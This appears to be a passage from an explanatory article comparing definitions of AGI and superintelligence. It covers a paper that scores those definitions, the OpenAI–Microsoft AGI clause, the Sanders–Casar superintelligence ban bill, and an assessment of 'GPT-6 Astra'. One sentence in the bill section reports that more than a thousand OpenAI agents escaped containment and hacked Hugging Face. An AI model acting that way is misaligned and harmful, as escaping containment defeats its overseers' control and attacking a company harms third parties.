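| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | How quickly AI learns to beat people at new tasks |

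Two of these definitions compare the sizes of leads, which requires a scale. Chess has one. If the median professional had a rating of 2,500 and the best player 2,850, the best player's lead would be 350 points, and a superintelligence would need a rating of 2,850 + 2 × 350 = 3,550. Nobody has a similar rating for legal advice or running a company.

The first three terms are about AI research and software, so they can't replace "AGI" for someone who wants to know how broad a system is. They are better for forecasting, because people who use them at least know which occupation they mean.

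### What a usable definition needs

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* assesses definitions for one particular purpose, letting independent people settle in public whether a system is an AGI. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria:

- **Testability:** Could competent people run a test and agree on the result?
- **Generality:** Does the definition require breadth across quite different fields, fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for?
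- **Autonomy:** Does it state whether a system must act by itself, or whether answering prompts is enough?
- **Standard of comparison:** Does it specify who or what the system has to match?
- **Stability:** Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years?

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits if a system is or is not called AGI, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the rule.

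The first five rows below are the paper's scores. The last row applies the paper's rules to a definition the paper doesn't cover, under which a system is an AGI if it proves the Riemann hypothesis.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Does most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
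| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Proves the Riemann hypothesis | High | Low | Low | High | High |

The first definition is weak because whoever claims that a system is an AGI can choose both the tasks and the humans it is compared with. OpenAI's definition uses workers as the comparison, but doesn't specify which occupations count or how good or cheap the work must be.

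Proving a named theorem works surprisingly well as a test. Anyone can run the proof checker, the standard doesn't depend on choosing a group of people, and the theorem will be the same in fifty years. The test scores low on autonomy because it doesn't specify whether the system may have a guide like Alpöge, which was Marcus's complaint. A vaguer test such as "makes Nobel-caliber discoveries" would lose most of these advantages, since people could argue afterwards about whether a discovery was of that caliber.

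Every version of the hard-problem standard will score low on generality, however precise the test, because the criterion requires breadth. Aguilera Briones justifies the criterion by saying that a replacement for an everyday concept should stay similar to it, and that generality is part of what people mean by general intelligence. That is reasonable, but it assumes the answer to the dispute between the two standards. The scores can help people who already want a definition based on breadth to pick a good one, but they can't show that the definition should be based on breadth.

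The paper also generously rates Chollet's definition high for testability because the ARC puzzles are a concrete test, but nobody can compute the formula they stand in for. Leading models now score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize declined to call one of them an AGI. If passing the test doesn't settle whether a model is an AGI, the definition is less testable than the paper's rating suggests.

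Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and he concedes that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. He also says that other purposes need other criteria. For example, a definition that triggers safety measures should allow some false alarms, as a smoke detector does, while a court or a public body needs a verdict it can defend.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

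For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of AGI. Microsoft has been OpenAI's main partner since 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology were linked to the arrival of AGI. The original terms let OpenAI decide when AGI had arrived, according to the paper, which relies on public reports and the companies' later statements.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Until OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and to offering OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Independent verification was an improvement, because OpenAI would have regained control of its technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would have benefited from a late declaration. But the panel would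 need to know what AGI meant to verify that OpenAI had reached it.

On April 27, 2026, the companies replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's license, no longer exclusive, would run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and subject to a cap. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI mentions simplicity and predictability in the announcement but not any difficulty in defining AGI, so we can't be sure that this was the reason for the change. Still, two companies can agree more easily on whether a date has passed than on whether AGI has been achieved.

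About four months later, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and OpenAI is largely to blame, partly because of the clause. Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman could hardly have spoken so loosely. A formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and if the panel had used OpenAI's published definition, it would have had to decide whether Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

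### Forecasts that depend on the wording

In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey predates the systems of 2026, so the 69-year gap is more interesting than either date. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job. Some respondents may have been thinking about how slowly employers would adopt the machines, but much of the gap probably comes from how the two questions were worded.

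The definition also matters when a single person makes both forecasts. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, his answer to "When will we have AGI?" is either 2028 or between 2031 and 2034, depending on the definition. A headline that quotes only a year omits the definition readers need to interpret it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

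On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so the definition of superintelligence matters.

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. This is an undemanding definition of AGI, since a machine with the abilities of an average adult would count as superintelligent.

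The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced later that month seems to set a higher bar. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that to meet it, a system has to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. That is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but a prosecutor would need to know whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field, and the wording could mean either.

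The bill also covers AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how broad its skills are. In theory, this could include a narrow system that designs weapons, provided it could also carry out the plan.

The bill also covers single abilities. According to Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw existing models.

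Reason is right about the wording. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the sponsors want. People who think current models are already too dangerous may be glad to ban them. Hacking is another precursor, and according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the announcement referred to the attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face. But someone who read only the word "superintelligence" in the title would expect the ban to cover future machines.

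The temporary pause on "advanced AI" uses the amount of computation in training, rather than ability, to decide which systems it covers. Stan reports that it applies to systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, which 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would finish in just under 12 days. A regulator can check the number of operations from a company's records, without choosing any tasks or people for comparison. But better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit will gradually let through more capable systems.

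The bill is unlikely to pass soon in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

### Three definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a good test case because its strengths and weaknesses are both well documented.

| Definition | Relevant evidence | Does Astra meet it? |
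|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks (the summary of the Sanders and Casar bill) | Learns most unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person; strong at mathematics, science and programming | Yes, if "human" means an ordinary adult |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Acceptable results on about 21% of freelance projects; no evidence of physical work | No |
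| Solves a problem that defeated the best experts (the hard-problem standard) | Nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier; helped to check the Navier–Stokes solution | Not on this evidence |

Astra is an illegal superintelligence under the first definition, but it isn't an AGI under the definition used by its maker, OpenAI. OpenAI's definition requires more because it compares Astra with people who do the work for a living, and clients would reject about four in five of Astra's freelance projects. Counting physical jobs would only lower the share of the work it can do.

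The third answer is no only because Astra has not solved a famous open problem by itself. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, and a stronger internal model, not Astra, produced the Navier–Stokes solution. If Astra solved one famous open problem by itself, the answer would change to yes, even though clients would still reject four in five of its freelance projects.
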